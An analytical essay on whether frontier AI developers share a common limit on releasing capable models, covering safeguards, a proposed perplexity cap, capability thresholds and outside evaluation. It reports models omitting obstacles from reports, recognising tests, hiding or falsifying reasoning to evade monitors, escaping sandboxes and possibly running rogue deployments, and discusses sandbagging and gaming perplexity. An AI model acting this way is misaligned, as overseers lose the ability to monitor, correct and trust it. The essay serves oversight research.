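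On 9 November Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to everyone and Mythos 5.2 to organisations it had approved. As with the previous pair, they are the same model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The pause that Amodei disclosed three weeks later therefore did not hold back every strong model that autumn. Either it started after this release, or Anthropic did not count an upgrade to an existing line as a new frontier model.

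OpenAI followed on 17 November with GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports OpenAI's claim that the new Astra scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on a test of long professional tasks at less than a third of the cost. Both new models reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released at its High level for self-improvement, the ability to help build better AI systems.

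OpenAI shelved its flagship GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved, then sold its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, within two months. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) as finding that the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, though they more often left known obstacles out of their reports. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

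OpenAI seems to have accepted a model that behaved roughly as well as the one it was already selling. That standard is understandable for a company replacing a product, but it allows acceptable risk to rise over time, because a more capable model can do more damage with the same rate of bad behaviour.

Zvi makes a similar objection. He expects tests to become more misleading as models learn to recognise them, so he takes similar scores as a sign that developers are falling behind.

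### Did OpenAI release the hacking skills it had restricted?

On 5 November OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, which only vetted security teams could use. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes it as a version of Astra built to keep vulnerability research in scope. GPT-6.2 went on general sale 12 days later, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* concluded that OpenAI was now selling everyone capabilities comparable to those it had just restricted. The article warned banks to assume that attackers had the same tools as their defenders.

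This confuses trained capability with deployed capability, so it isn't strong evidence against a lasting limit. GPT-6.2 Astra is better at hacking than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports an internal test on flaws in Chrome and its JavaScript engine that had become public between June and August. The model ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Even the lighter Sol reached 50.5%.

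The security firm Irregular also tested GPT-6.2 Astra, which found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used systems. One flaw let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system without permission. No model succeeded against a fully protected target, though, and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved.

OpenAI responded by tightening default restrictions on high-risk requests. The company acknowledges that this blocks some legitimate research and that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cybersecurity work. Ordinary customers therefore got models with more trained capability than their predecessor but less deployed capability in cybersecurity.

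PYMNTS may still be right about determined attackers. In early tests, the GPT-6.2 models were easier to jailbreak than GPT-6 Astra. Before release, OpenAI adjusted what the models refuse, but Zvi thinks this only partly fixed the problem. OpenAI's 53.5% is therefore an upper limit on what the public can get.

### Separate decisions or an agreed limit?

For most of the year, the companies had no shared standard that could have set the limit. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, their main shared commitment was the 2024 Seoul text, which let each company choose its own thresholds. The six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September, after four of the six decisions in the table, and SAFA had still not opened by early December. Google announced Argon the day after signing, but it had already chosen the defenders who would get the model first, and vetting them surely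 took longer than a day.

These decisions would probably have been much the same without the Seoul commitments, since Anthropic and OpenAI had both published their first safety frameworks in 2023, before the Seoul summit.

Amodei calls Anthropic's steps "voluntary and unilateral". He credits the White House accord with encouraging other companies to admit embedded evaluators, but doesn't cite it as a reason for the pause on releases.

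November is a better test because three companies made decisions about strong cyber models within a few weeks of each other. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. OpenAI tightened its default restrictions eight days later. Google had initially withheld Carbon from ordinary customers.

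Anthropic and OpenAI differ less than they appear to. Anthropic says its safeguards are as robust as before, so the drop in blocks may come mostly from classifiers that wrongly block fewer harmless requests. Fable 5.2 still refuses to write exploits or carry out penetration tests, in which someone attacks a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI had to correct a model that was easier to jailbreak than the previous one. The two companies could therefore have moved in opposite directions toward the same target, if Anthropic started too strict and OpenAI too loose.

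Anthropic's and OpenAI's responses to inadequate safeguards are harder to reconcile with a common target. Anthropic found its classifiers too weak for its next models and stopped general releases. OpenAI found weaknesses in GPT-6.2, made adjustments and released it. The cases are not identical, because Anthropic's unreleased models may be more dangerous than GPT-6.2. But if the companies had agreed on how good a safeguard must be before a launch, at least one of them would probably have mentioned it.

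Similar decisions are also weaker evidence of an agreement than they seem. Suppose that two companies following an agreed limit would treat comparable models alike 90% of the time. Companies deciding separately would still treat them alike 60% of the time, because they face the same risks and sell to the same customers. Each match then favours an agreement by a factor of

0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5,

while each mismatch favours separate decisions by a factor of

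0.4 / 0.1 = 4.

Three matches multiply the odds of an agreement by about 3.4, and a single mismatch divides the odds by more than that. The percentages are invented and the cases are not fully independent, but the calculation shows why the differences between the companies deserve more attention than the fact that they all restricted something.

Willison notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5 both cost $10 per million input tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) and $50 per million output tokens. Anthropic cut its price to $8 and $40 with Fable 5.2, and OpenAI charged the same for GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later. The companies could match prices without a secret agreement because each can read the other's price list. They could match release restrictions in the same way, by reading each other's release announcements.

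One company's restriction can influence another's without any shared standard. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all have programmes that give vetted defenders more access than the public. Mythos Preview was the most prominent early example, and if Anthropic had sold it to everyone in April, Google might not have made its paying customers wait for Argon. Amodei hopes a race to the top will work in roughly this way.

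So far, the companies have mostly copied each other's choice of who gets access first, but not how long everyone else waits. That wait was about two months for Mythos and 13 days for Argon.

OpenAI and Anthropic also signed a joint letter with other developers about "pacing" the frontier, Axios reported on 1 September in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Both companies were releasing some models to selected partners first and slowing others down, but neither was stopping. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra within days. The letter may have made delays easier to defend to investors and staff, but it evidently didn't prevent that launch.

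Anthropic acted similarly in June. The Next Web reports that on 5 June the company published a paper calling for a coordinated slowdown among frontier labs, without promising to pause alone. Four days later it released Fable 5, which topped every major benchmark. Both actions are what one would expect if Anthropic wanted a common limit but didn't think one existed.

### Safeguards, governments and money

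Most of the cases fit the explanation that the companies' safeguards were not ready. Anthropic gives this reason for its November pause, and Google wanted time to adjust the guardrails on both Argon and Carbon. This also explains why a developer can release a delayed model once it finishes the classifier, without anyone changing their mind about how dangerous the model is.

Safeguards can become inadequate even if they never get worse. Imagine that users send 10,000 requests for an attack on a browser and that a classifier misses 1% of them. The model then works on 100 requests. If it succeeds as often as GPT-6 Astra did in OpenAI's browser test, about 32 people get a working attack. At GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate, about 54 do. To bring the number back to 32, the developer has to reduce the share of missed requests to

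1% × 31.5 / 53.5 ≈ 0.59%.

A classifier that was good enough in September would therefore miss too much in November. Real attackers would make the problem harder by retrying and adapting their requests. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, an analysis in the business newsletter Stratechery, accepts that Anthropic's caution with Mythos was justified but points out that users can jailbreak guardrails. If safeguards improve more slowly than models, delays should lengthen even without a new rule.

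The companies still have to decide how many misses they will accept. Anthropic's published tests suggest that it had no fixed maximum for how often a model could go outside its test environment. Help Net Security reports results from more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened environment, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used outside files or login details in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic had already released both of those models to selected users.

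OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over a problem that sounds related. The companies used different tests, so these figures don't show whether Anthropic tolerated more than OpenAI did. Anthropic also warns that the 5.2 models more often suspected they were being tested, which makes it harder to predict how they will behave outside tests.

Government pressure mattered most in the first half of the year. The White House blocked wider access to Mythos, and the government's suspension of Fable 5 in June gave every American developer a reason to be careful. Google took part in the government's voluntary review before releasing Argon, according to Voice of Sikkim. But the reports on the autumn decisions don't mention an order to hold a model back. Fear of another suspension may have contributed to some of those decisions, and companies would have little reason to say so.

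A shortage of computing power explains the restricted releases less well. A company short of chips would normally raise prices or ration access, but Anthropic and OpenAI both cut their flagship prices by 20% in November. Google introduced Argon at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and planned to double both prices later.

Cost probably does determine what people on free plans get. They didn't get Argon when paying users did in October, and Geekweek reports that OpenAI gave no date for adding GPT-6.2 to its free plan or its cheapest paid one. Safety probably doesn't explain this, because people who can pay for a subscription are no safer as customers than people who can't. In November, safeguards limited what most GPT-6.2 users could do with the model, but people on the free plan couldn't use it at all for commercial reasons.

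A company might also restrict a weak model to make it seem dangerous, but the pattern of restricted launches doesn't depend on this motive. Voice of Sikkim relays a Bloomberg report that some people at Google feared Argon would not match its rivals, and a restricted launch would have given Google more time while making the model look powerful. But Artificial Analysis reportedly rated Argon level with GPT-6 Astra, and Google later gave Carbon the same kind of launch even though Carbon came first on that firm's index.

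Liability is harder to assess. Fairwind's ban on sharing access would help Google establish who was responsible for an attack, and a vetted customer is easier to sue than an anonymous one. Anthropic also had new shareholders to consider after it went public on 19 November. Its value reached $2 trillion on the first day and had settled at around $1.3 trillion by the time of Amodei's essay. Shareholders would lose a great deal after a disaster, but they also lose revenue when Anthropic delays a launch. None of the companies named legal risk as its reason for holding back, though a company would be unlikely to announce that.

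### The models that stay inside

The public has at least heard of every model in the restricted releases. In *AI employees sound alarm* (Axios, 24 November), Mills (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than any they had put on sale. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Some people inside and outside the companies were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

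Mills cites more than two dozen unnamed sources, which is a lot for a story about two secretive companies. Employees who criticise their employer have good reason to stay anonymous, but readers can't tell how many of these sources had used the models or worked on safety. "Many employees" could mean a large share of the research staff or a few dozen people in companies with thousands. The sources also disagreed about whether better techniques could solve the problem.

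Their technical worries fit with what developers publish about released models. Mills explains that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, also teaches it to look for ways to cheat. Developers have relied on a model's written reasoning to catch this. The sources say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. OpenAI describes a milder form of the same problem in its report on GPT-6.2 Astra.

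The companies didn't dispute the gap in their replies. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility began during training. In an essay six days later, Amodei confirmed that Anthropic had restricted its own employees' use of a frontier model, so at least part of the account now has a named source.

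Some evidence of what the unreleased models can do is also public. An Anthropic mathematician used a research version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. These results suggest that the unreleased models are much better at mathematics than the released ones, though Zvi still described the Riemann proof as "claimed" in November. They don't show how much better the same models are at hacking or biology, the abilities the companies restrict.

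Every developer has unreleased models because it has to finish and test a model before selling it, so a gap of a few months would be ordinary. The unusual part of Mills's report is the belief that some models might never be released. If Anthropic and OpenAI each decided to keep their best models for internal use, they would impose the tightest limit on deployed capability so far, without any agreement between them.

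A standard that applies only before a release, like the first stage of Hassabis's plan, would not cover models that companies keep for their own use. The White House accord covers training as well, but lets each company decide what counts as a problem. The companies would also keep the advantage of using the models themselves, which would give rivals good reason to build equally strong models even if none planned to sell them.

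One idea in Mills's report is to keep the strongest models inside the companies and let outsiders use them only through products built for particular kinds of work. Anthropic already does something like this with Mythos 5.2. Even business customers outside Anthropic's cyber programme can use the model through Claude Security, which scans code for flaws and checks whether they have been fixed. Through this product, customers can use the model to find flaws, but they can't give it whatever instructions they like.

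## Whether developers can measure a common limit

Rules about releases don't cover the models that Anthropic and OpenAI keep for their own use. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a limit that would cover them. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he asks developers to agree on a level of general ability that none of them will exceed until people are better at understanding and monitoring what AI systems do.

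Such a rule would set a score at which development stops and a milestone, a concrete advance in safety, that allows it to continue up to the next agreed score. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

Pachocki thinks this is urgent because progress in mathematics came suddenly. OpenAI had been testing its models on unsolved problems for more than a year when an upgraded model began to produce important results, one after another. He thinks the same could happen as soon as 2027 in research on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. He doubts that work on monitoring would keep up.

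### What log-perplexity measures

A language model reads text one token at a time and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability was 90%, the loss is −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11. If it was 1%, the loss is about 4.61. *Cross-entropy loss* is the average over a text of *N* tokens:

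*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*(*x*ₖ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ₋₁).

*L* is also called log-perplexity because it is the natural logarithm of perplexity. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) explains that a perplexity of *k* means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among *k* equally likely tokens.

OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its models since GPT-3.5. The perplexities in the table follow from its figures, assuming it used natural logarithms.

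| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Ability OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Model that began resolving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 2.14 | Original mathematics |
| Next window | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Unknown |

A score means very little unless the reader knows which text and method produced it. OpenAI's test text is a fixed snapshot of its own code that it held out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Code is repetitive, which helps explain why the numbers are so low. On a standard English benchmark, *Mind the Gaps* gives 17.5 as a typical word-level perplexity for a strong model.

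Pachocki admits that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which score, which matters a lot for a cap. Nobody has shown that danger begins at 0.70. OpenAI singled out the range from 0.68 to 0.70 because it expects new abilities there, but it doesn't know what they will be. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, likes the metric but doubts that the mathematics result proves much about it. Almost everything about these models improves over time, so two things that improve together need not be closely related.

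It is also unclear how big an advance a given drop in loss represents. No model can reach a loss of zero, because text is never fully predictable, and nobody knows where the floor is. If the floor is 0.60 for OpenAI's code, GPT-4 removed about 21% of the avoidable loss that GPT-3.5 still had (0.08 out of 0.39), and going from 0.70 to 0.68 would remove 20% of the avoidable loss remaining at 0.70 (0.02 out of 0.10). If the floor is 0.40, the same two steps remove 14% and 7%. Developers negotiating over a difference of 0.02 therefore wouldn't know whether it was as big an advance as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 or half as big.

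### Comparing one company's score with another's

Developers split text into tokens in different ways, and log-perplexity is an average per token. Imagine a text of 1,000 bytes on which two models each have a total loss of 200 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). They predict the text equally well. The first developer's software splits it into 250 tokens and the second's into 320:

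200 / 250 = 0.80 and 200 / 320 = 0.625.

Under a cap of 0.70, the first developer may continue, but the second has broken the agreement. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are in roughly this position. Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word, so they would look closer to any fixed limit than OpenAI's models of the same quality.

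The usual repair is to divide by the length of the text in bytes, which doesn't depend on how anyone splits it. The technical guide *loss evaluation* gives the formula for bits per byte, which is the total loss in nats divided by ln 2 times the number of bytes. Both models then get the same score:

200 / (0.693 × 1,000) ≈ 0.29.

Equivalently, a cap of 0.70 per token for the first developer would have to be 0.70 × 250/320 ≈ 0.55 for the second. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* describes several older corrections, including one based on character counts. On the day of the proposal, three OpenAI employees replied to the objection, saying that the adjustment was easy and that the company had not proposed a specific rule. They seem to be right about the arithmetic. Davidmanheim's complaint is more about manners, since a company that wants rivals to join shouldn't leave them to explain why its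 metric is unfair to them.

OpenAI's own chart may have a similar problem. Zvi worries that OpenAI did not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A newer tokenizer usually produces fewer and longer tokens, which raises the loss per token. Without a correction, OpenAI's progress would probably look smaller than it was. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, suspects that the shape of the curve comes partly from how it was measured. Zvi doubts this, though OpenAI concedes that it had little test data.

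Microsoft has shown that developers can compare models directly. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, reported that MAI-2 Base had a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, which Microsoft used with OpenAI's permission. That is close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. But Suleyman calls this a special case because Microsoft uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI and had access to the text. Other companies would need to measure bits per byte on a different test set.

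Choosing that test set is harder than converting the units. Developers train on different mixtures of data, so a model from a company that specialises in programming will do better on OpenAI's code than an equally capable model trained on more scientific papers. Pachocki says that code is a poor guide to the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3, because of the data they were trained on. A fairer test would draw on many kinds of text, but the companies would have to agree on how much weight to give each kind, and each company would know which weights favour it. They also can't publish the text, because it would end up in somebody's training data.

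For now, Zvi would accept numbers that can't be compared across companies. If every company published its own series, outsiders could at least see which ones were speeding up. Anthropic and Google have not joined in. Zvi thinks securities law may be why Anthropic hasn't. The company is in a quiet period until 14 December following its stock market flotation, and if it published a number now, investors might ask why something so important wasn't in the prospectus.

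### What a low score leaves out

The most serious weakness, which Pachocki lists, is that letting a model reason step by step before it answers makes it far more capable without reducing its perplexity. The same is true of much of *post-training*, the later stages in which developers teach a pretrained model to follow instructions, use tools and solve problems.

OpenAI's chart suggests how much a limit on base models would leave out. According to Zvi, it shows little difference between the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 therefore came from post-training and reasoning. If the industry had agreed in 2023 on a limit slightly below GPT-4's score, it might have stopped GPT-4.5, a bigger model, and allowed almost everything else. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a limit would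 have more effect today. But developers who can't improve the base model would surely put more effort into the stages that the limit doesn't cover.

Pachocki says limits should be based on perplexity "and other measurements". That is sensible, but he doesn't name the other measurements, and developers would have to rely mostly on those to measure reasoning and tool use.

Perplexity also isn't quite a measure of being right. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, work in the simplest possible setting, where a model answers yes-or-no questions, is right with frequency *a*, and always gives its chosen answer the same probability *c*. Its log-perplexity is

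−*a* ln *c* − (1 − *a*) ln(1 − *c*).

A model that is right 90% of the time and 90% confident in its answers has a log loss of 0.33, where lower is better. A model that is right 92% of the time but 99% confident scores worse, at 0.38, because log loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A cap based on log loss would therefore rank the second model as less capable, even though it answers more questions correctly.

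In the same paper, Veličković and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove that averaging can hide a complete failure when models copy long strings of 0s and 1s. A model that reliably copies a long row of 0s will fail on some similar string, such as one that ends in a single 1, but the mistake affects one symbol out of thousands, so the average loss still approaches zero. They found the predicted pattern in a small model they trained and, with more noise, in Google's Gemma 3 4B. A shared limit based on average loss could also miss a dangerous new skill. If a model learned the few decisive steps in writing an exploit, its average loss over a large body of code would hardly change.

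Perplexity can still be useful for tracking big changes. The yes-or-no example depends on a difference of two percentage points in accuracy, while OpenAI's models have gone from 0.99 to 0.76 on the same text. But the problems above make a single score a bad way to decide a close case.

A cap would also reverse the usual incentive to cheat, because companies normally want low perplexity and a company near a cap would want it high. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks developers could easily raise perplexity with almost no damage to the skills they care about. If a developer blended its model's predictions with 10% random guessing across the whole vocabulary, the loss would rise by at most −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105, so a model with a true loss of 0.66 could report about 0.76. The blend barely changes which token the model prefers, and the developer can switch it off after the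 test. Davidmanheim accepts that deliberate sabotage is easy but thinks perplexity is otherwise harder to game than most measures. An evaluator with the weights could rule out this crude version of the trick by running the model without the blend.

### A cap on training and its effect on releases

Pachocki's limit applies to development, so it would cover a model from the day it existed, including one that the developer never meant to sell. Under a capability threshold, a company usually decides what to do with a model after testing it. Developers can check the loss at intervals during pretraining, so they could stop a run before it exceeded the limit.

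The effect on customers would be less direct. A deployed model can't be more capable than the trained model behind it, so a cap on training limits every release, but that limit may be far above what the public gets. Anthropic already uses classifiers to block Fable 5.1's users from writing exploits. If a training cap had made the underlying model a little weaker, those users would have noticed no difference in exploit writing, because the classifiers would still have blocked it. They would have noticed a weaker product in ordinary programming, where Fable 5.1 does almost as well as the unrestricted version.

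Even there, a cap would take time to affect the models customers use. Zvi notes that OpenAI's chart has a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model. If OpenAI stopped pretraining at 0.70, it could spend months releasing models it had already trained and then improve them through post-training, so people outside the company might not see a difference for a year.

A cap also can't determine which users should have access to which capabilities. Two models with the same base could be sold with very different safeguards, and both would comply.

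Stein-Perlman rejects limits on model capability as a way to slow the industry down, because researchers would keep finding better training methods during the pause, and the pause might end suddenly if a foreign competitor stole those methods. He would rather cap computing power or require a delay between building a model and using it. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking in a personal capacity, pointed out a weakness in capping computing power. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from getting more out of the same chips, an improvement that perplexity would capture but a count of chips would miss.

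The proposal still lacks details it would need to become a rule. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki gave no first limit and no date. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the milestone, how to measure it and who would verify it are also undecided. Sam Altman wants to discuss the metric among the companies that signed the White House accord, which are due to have minimum standards by the end of January. Those companies would find it much easier to agree to publish perplexity than to agree to stop at 0.70.

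### Comparing the companies' own thresholds

The alternative is to build a common limit from the capability thresholds companies already have. These describe what a finished model can do, so they reflect the effects of reasoning and post-training. The table lists the thresholds for biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's come from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which it is now rewriting, and Google's come from the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic's biology thresholds come from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and its cybersecurity tiers come from the policy it wrote to comply with the law.

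| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, lower level | High: gives someone with basic training meaningful help in making a known threat | CB-1: gives someone with a basic technical background meaningful help in making a known weapon | Uplift level 1: helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Biology, upper level | Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process without people | CB-2: could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon | No second level |
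| Cyber, lower level | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws by itself | Lower tier, where Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 | Uplift level 1: helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Cyber, upper level | Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets | Upper tier | No second level |

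OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's CB-1 are so similar in biology that the two companies could adopt one definition with little compromise. Google's wording is different in kind because, to apply it, Google has to estimate how much extra harm to expect, which depends on how many people want to cause a disaster as well as on the model.

The cyber levels are harder to match. OpenAI placed both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra at Critical, while Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two tiers. OpenAI's models might be better at hacking, or Anthropic's upper tier might equally start at a higher level of danger. Both companies withheld exploit writing from the public despite the different labels, so customers couldn't have predicted from the labels what access each company would give them.

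Even if developers agreed on the wording, each company would still choose its own tests. "Meaningful help" has no standard unit of measurement. One developer may run its experiment with biologists who have doctorates and another with students, and the same model will look more useful in the experiment with students. Small choices affect automated tests too. Mythos 5.1, for example, got further in ExploitBench because the software prompted it to keep going. A common threshold would therefore require the same tasks, number of attempts and computing power per attempt, plus somebody to update them as models improve. This would take much more work than agreeing on a text and counting bytes, but it would at least measure something people are afraid of.

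### What outside evaluators can check

METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, with deeper access than any other outside group has publicly described having at a frontier developer. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR interviewed employees and analysed internal data that the company provided over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

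METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of improvement had roughly doubled in a year, but readers have to take this largely on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argues that the details would have shown other developers how to go faster.

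To apply a shared limit, developers might only need to share whether each model exceeds it, without the evidence behind the result. OpenAI can learn whether an Anthropic model scored above or below 0.70 without knowing how it was trained, as long as both companies trust whoever ran the test. They could ask METR, a government institute or, if it opens, SAFA to run it.

Judgments about whether a model has reached a capability threshold are easier to dispute. Anthropic's policy sets special commitments for models that could double the pace of AI progress. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just under two and a figure above two described as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from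 one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" after she read the assessment METR published alongside the review. Even after 11 weeks of privileged access, METR's estimate had an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3, so a rule that depends on a factor of exactly two would do little to settle whether rival developers had crossed the limit.

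Perplexity is easier to measure, because an evaluator with the weights can quickly determine it to two or three decimal places. The evaluator would choose a secret text, run the base model on it without the developer's help, and divide the total loss by the text's length in bytes. It would then have to confirm, soon enough that cheating isn't worthwhile, that nobody in the company had trained a better model. That requires records of training runs and chip use, which employee-level access might provide but a few days with a finished model would not.

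METR has already had access to several rival developers' models at once. *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study in which METR used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information on how the companies used them. The main finding was that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without people knowing. The four companies gave METR this access voluntarily. It is unclear whether they would still do so if a bad result meant stopping a training run.

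### When models recognise a test

Tests of behaviour lose value when a model can tell that it is in one. Imagine a model that misbehaves in 2% of real tasks but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Evaluators will see misbehaviour in

2% × (1 − 0.8) = 0.4%

of their tests, so 1,000 trials produce about four cases instead of 20. If the next model recognises 99% of tests, the expected number falls to 0.2 and most evaluators will see nothing at all. The second model looks safer and may be exactly as bad. The error can't be corrected afterwards without knowing how often the model recognised the test, and a model that conceals its reasoning makes that hard to find out.

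Capability tests have a related problem, since a model that had learned that a high score would lead to restrictions could deliberately do badly. Perplexity is probably less exposed to this. The evaluator reads the probabilities a base model gives to a fixed text, before any training to pursue goals, so the model has no task to fail on purpose. Pachocki doesn't make this argument, but it may be one of the better reasons to include perplexity in the measurements.

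The milestone raises the same difficulty. Developers may cross the limit once they can monitor AI behaviour well enough, and to show that, they have to test monitors on models that may know they are being watched. Pachocki expects this awareness to increase in the window from 0.68 to 0.70, and expects the main current methods of auditing alignment to get worse. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are also becoming harder to measure, even in public models.

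Stein-Perlman thinks nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, or is likely to find out soon. If he is right, a cap whose milestone required such evidence could last for years, and companies under commercial pressure would be tempted to accept a weaker milestone. One possible test would be to have a separate team secretly train a model to misbehave, then see whether the monitor catches it. The companies could agree on a pass mark, such as catching 95 out of 100 planted faults. They would still have to judge whether planted faults are as hard to find as those a model develops by itself.

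## How well self-regulation has worked in AI and in older industries

A shared pass mark would matter only if developers kept to it even when that became expensive. AI companies have made joint promises since 2023, and researchers have checked some of them. Other industries have tried to regulate themselves for much longer.

### The record of AI companies

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 15 companies that signed the commitments in 2023, plus Apple, which signed in July 2024. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models. A company got a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-question pairs, agreed on 76% of them, and settled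 the rest with their colleagues.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, while Apple scored 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Membership might help companies keep their promises, but companies that were already doing what they promised may also be more likely to join. Wang and colleagues suspect something similar about the first companies to sign, which outscored later ones by 24 points.

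Companies did best on promises that demanded little of them. All 16 published their models' capabilities, which also advertises the models. Red-teaming, the promise most closely tied to release decisions, averaged only 35%. Seven companies had published evidence of internal red-teaming, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that theirs covered every kind of risk named in the commitments. The lowest average, for protecting model weights from theft, was either 17% or 23%, because the paper gives Palantir no marks in one place and full marks in another.

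A zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security.

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because each company promised to publish a safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 20 signatories, of which 12 had published one, so eight had apparently not kept the one promise the public could verify. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still found no framework from Mistral or Z.ai more than a year after the deadline.

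The published frameworks vary a lot in quality. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded all 12 against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. These are low scores on a deliberately demanding test, so they don't mean that Anthropic did a third of what it should. But a company that copied the best provision on each point from its competitors would have scored 54%. (The researchers work at SaferAI, which helped to write the framework that came third, by the Emirati company G42.)

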